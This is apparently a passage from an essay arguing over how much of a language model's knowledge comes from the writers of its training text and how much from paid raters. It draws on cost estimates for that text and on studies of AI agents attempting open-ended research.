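Experts probably contribute most in areas that the training text covers poorly, such as unwritten professional practice, because a lab can only get such knowledge by asking someone who has it. A consultant may know, for example, that clients ignore any memo without a recommendation on the first page, although no textbook mentions it.

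### The people who wrote the training text

If raters did not supply most of a model's knowledge, other people did, by writing the books, articles, code and forum posts on which the base model trained. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay for this text. They studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, and assumed that people would write at 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

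cost = number of words ÷ 1,800 words an hour × $3.85

The same formula gives a rough comparison between LIMA's examples and the text behind its base model. LIMA trained on about 750,000 tokens. Meta trained the base model on about 1.4 trillion. Counting three words for every four tokens gives these figures:

| Text | Words | Cost at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| A novel | 70,000 | $150 |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | About 560,000 | About $1,200 |
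| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 40 million | $85,560 |
| Training text of LIMA's base model | About 1 trillion | About $2.2 billion |

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that, for every model they studied, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training itself, including hardware and energy. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Developers paid almost nothing for most of the text because they copied it from the internet. Three of the ten organisations studied would have owed the writers more than a year's revenue.

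The estimate is deliberately low because it covers the cost of typing but not of thought or research. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* spent $32 million on its fifteenth edition, excluding printing, which is nearly 400 times the figure in the table. The estimate may also be too high in another respect, because it assigns the same value to every word, including spam and repeated descriptions of the same film. A developer who had to pay for text might need far less of it. Replacement cost also doesn't measure how much each piece of writing adds to a model's abilities.

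The two quantities of text would still differ vastly even if the estimates were far off. This difference supports the hidden-labour thesis in Casilli's broad sense, because people supplied most of a chatbot's knowledge. It counts against a narrower version that credits raters. Yet labs pay experts billions of dollars for judgements and have paid most of the writers nothing.

Learning from people does not by itself make a model's intelligence merely apparent. Doctors also learn most of medicine from other people's writing, and the test of their intelligence is whether they can apply that knowledge to a patient whom no textbook describes. In mathematics and programming, at least, models can do more than repeat what people gave them. R1-Zero solved contest problems by methods it had worked out through trial and error, and AlphaEvolve found a procedure that no one had written down.

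### Work that no program can check

R1-Zero and AlphaEvolve both worked on problems where a program could check the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Gray and Suri made a similar distinction in 2019, when they discounted a computer's victories at the board game go because its rules are fixed and winning is clearly defined. They thought that for most real work, such as choosing the best wedding venue, machines would always need people's help.

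Kapoor and colleagues base their case partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In that study, researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

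The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew which approach had worked for them, which may have made them less receptive to another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The result still fits with other evidence in that survey. On NatureBench, a set of tasks taken from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, agents matched the published results in only a minority of cases. Those tasks had a definite result to aim for, so agents may struggle partly because the work is long and messy, and not only because it lacks an automatic check.

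If the gap is real, human judgement should matter most there, because no program can supply the reward. But the gap also weakens the claim that raters gave models their ability to reason. Experts have been writing rubrics for open-ended work for some time, yet the agents failed exactly where that expertise should have helped. They succeeded mostly in engineering, where a model can run its own code and see the result.

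Judging research is also hard for people. In an earlier experiment described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the human projects. A lab that had trained a model on the first set of ratings would have rewarded ideas for sounding original. To reward good research, it would have to pay people to carry out each idea before anyone rated it, which could take months.

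People supplied most of a model's knowledge, if "people" includes everyone who wrote the training text. Raters added a smaller share, mostly in specialist fields. Much of a model's reasoning ability comes from the same text and, in mathematics and programming, from practice on tasks that are checked automatically. If labs find an affordable way to train models on experts' judgements of finished research, and the gap then closes, the case that raters taught models to reason will be much stronger.
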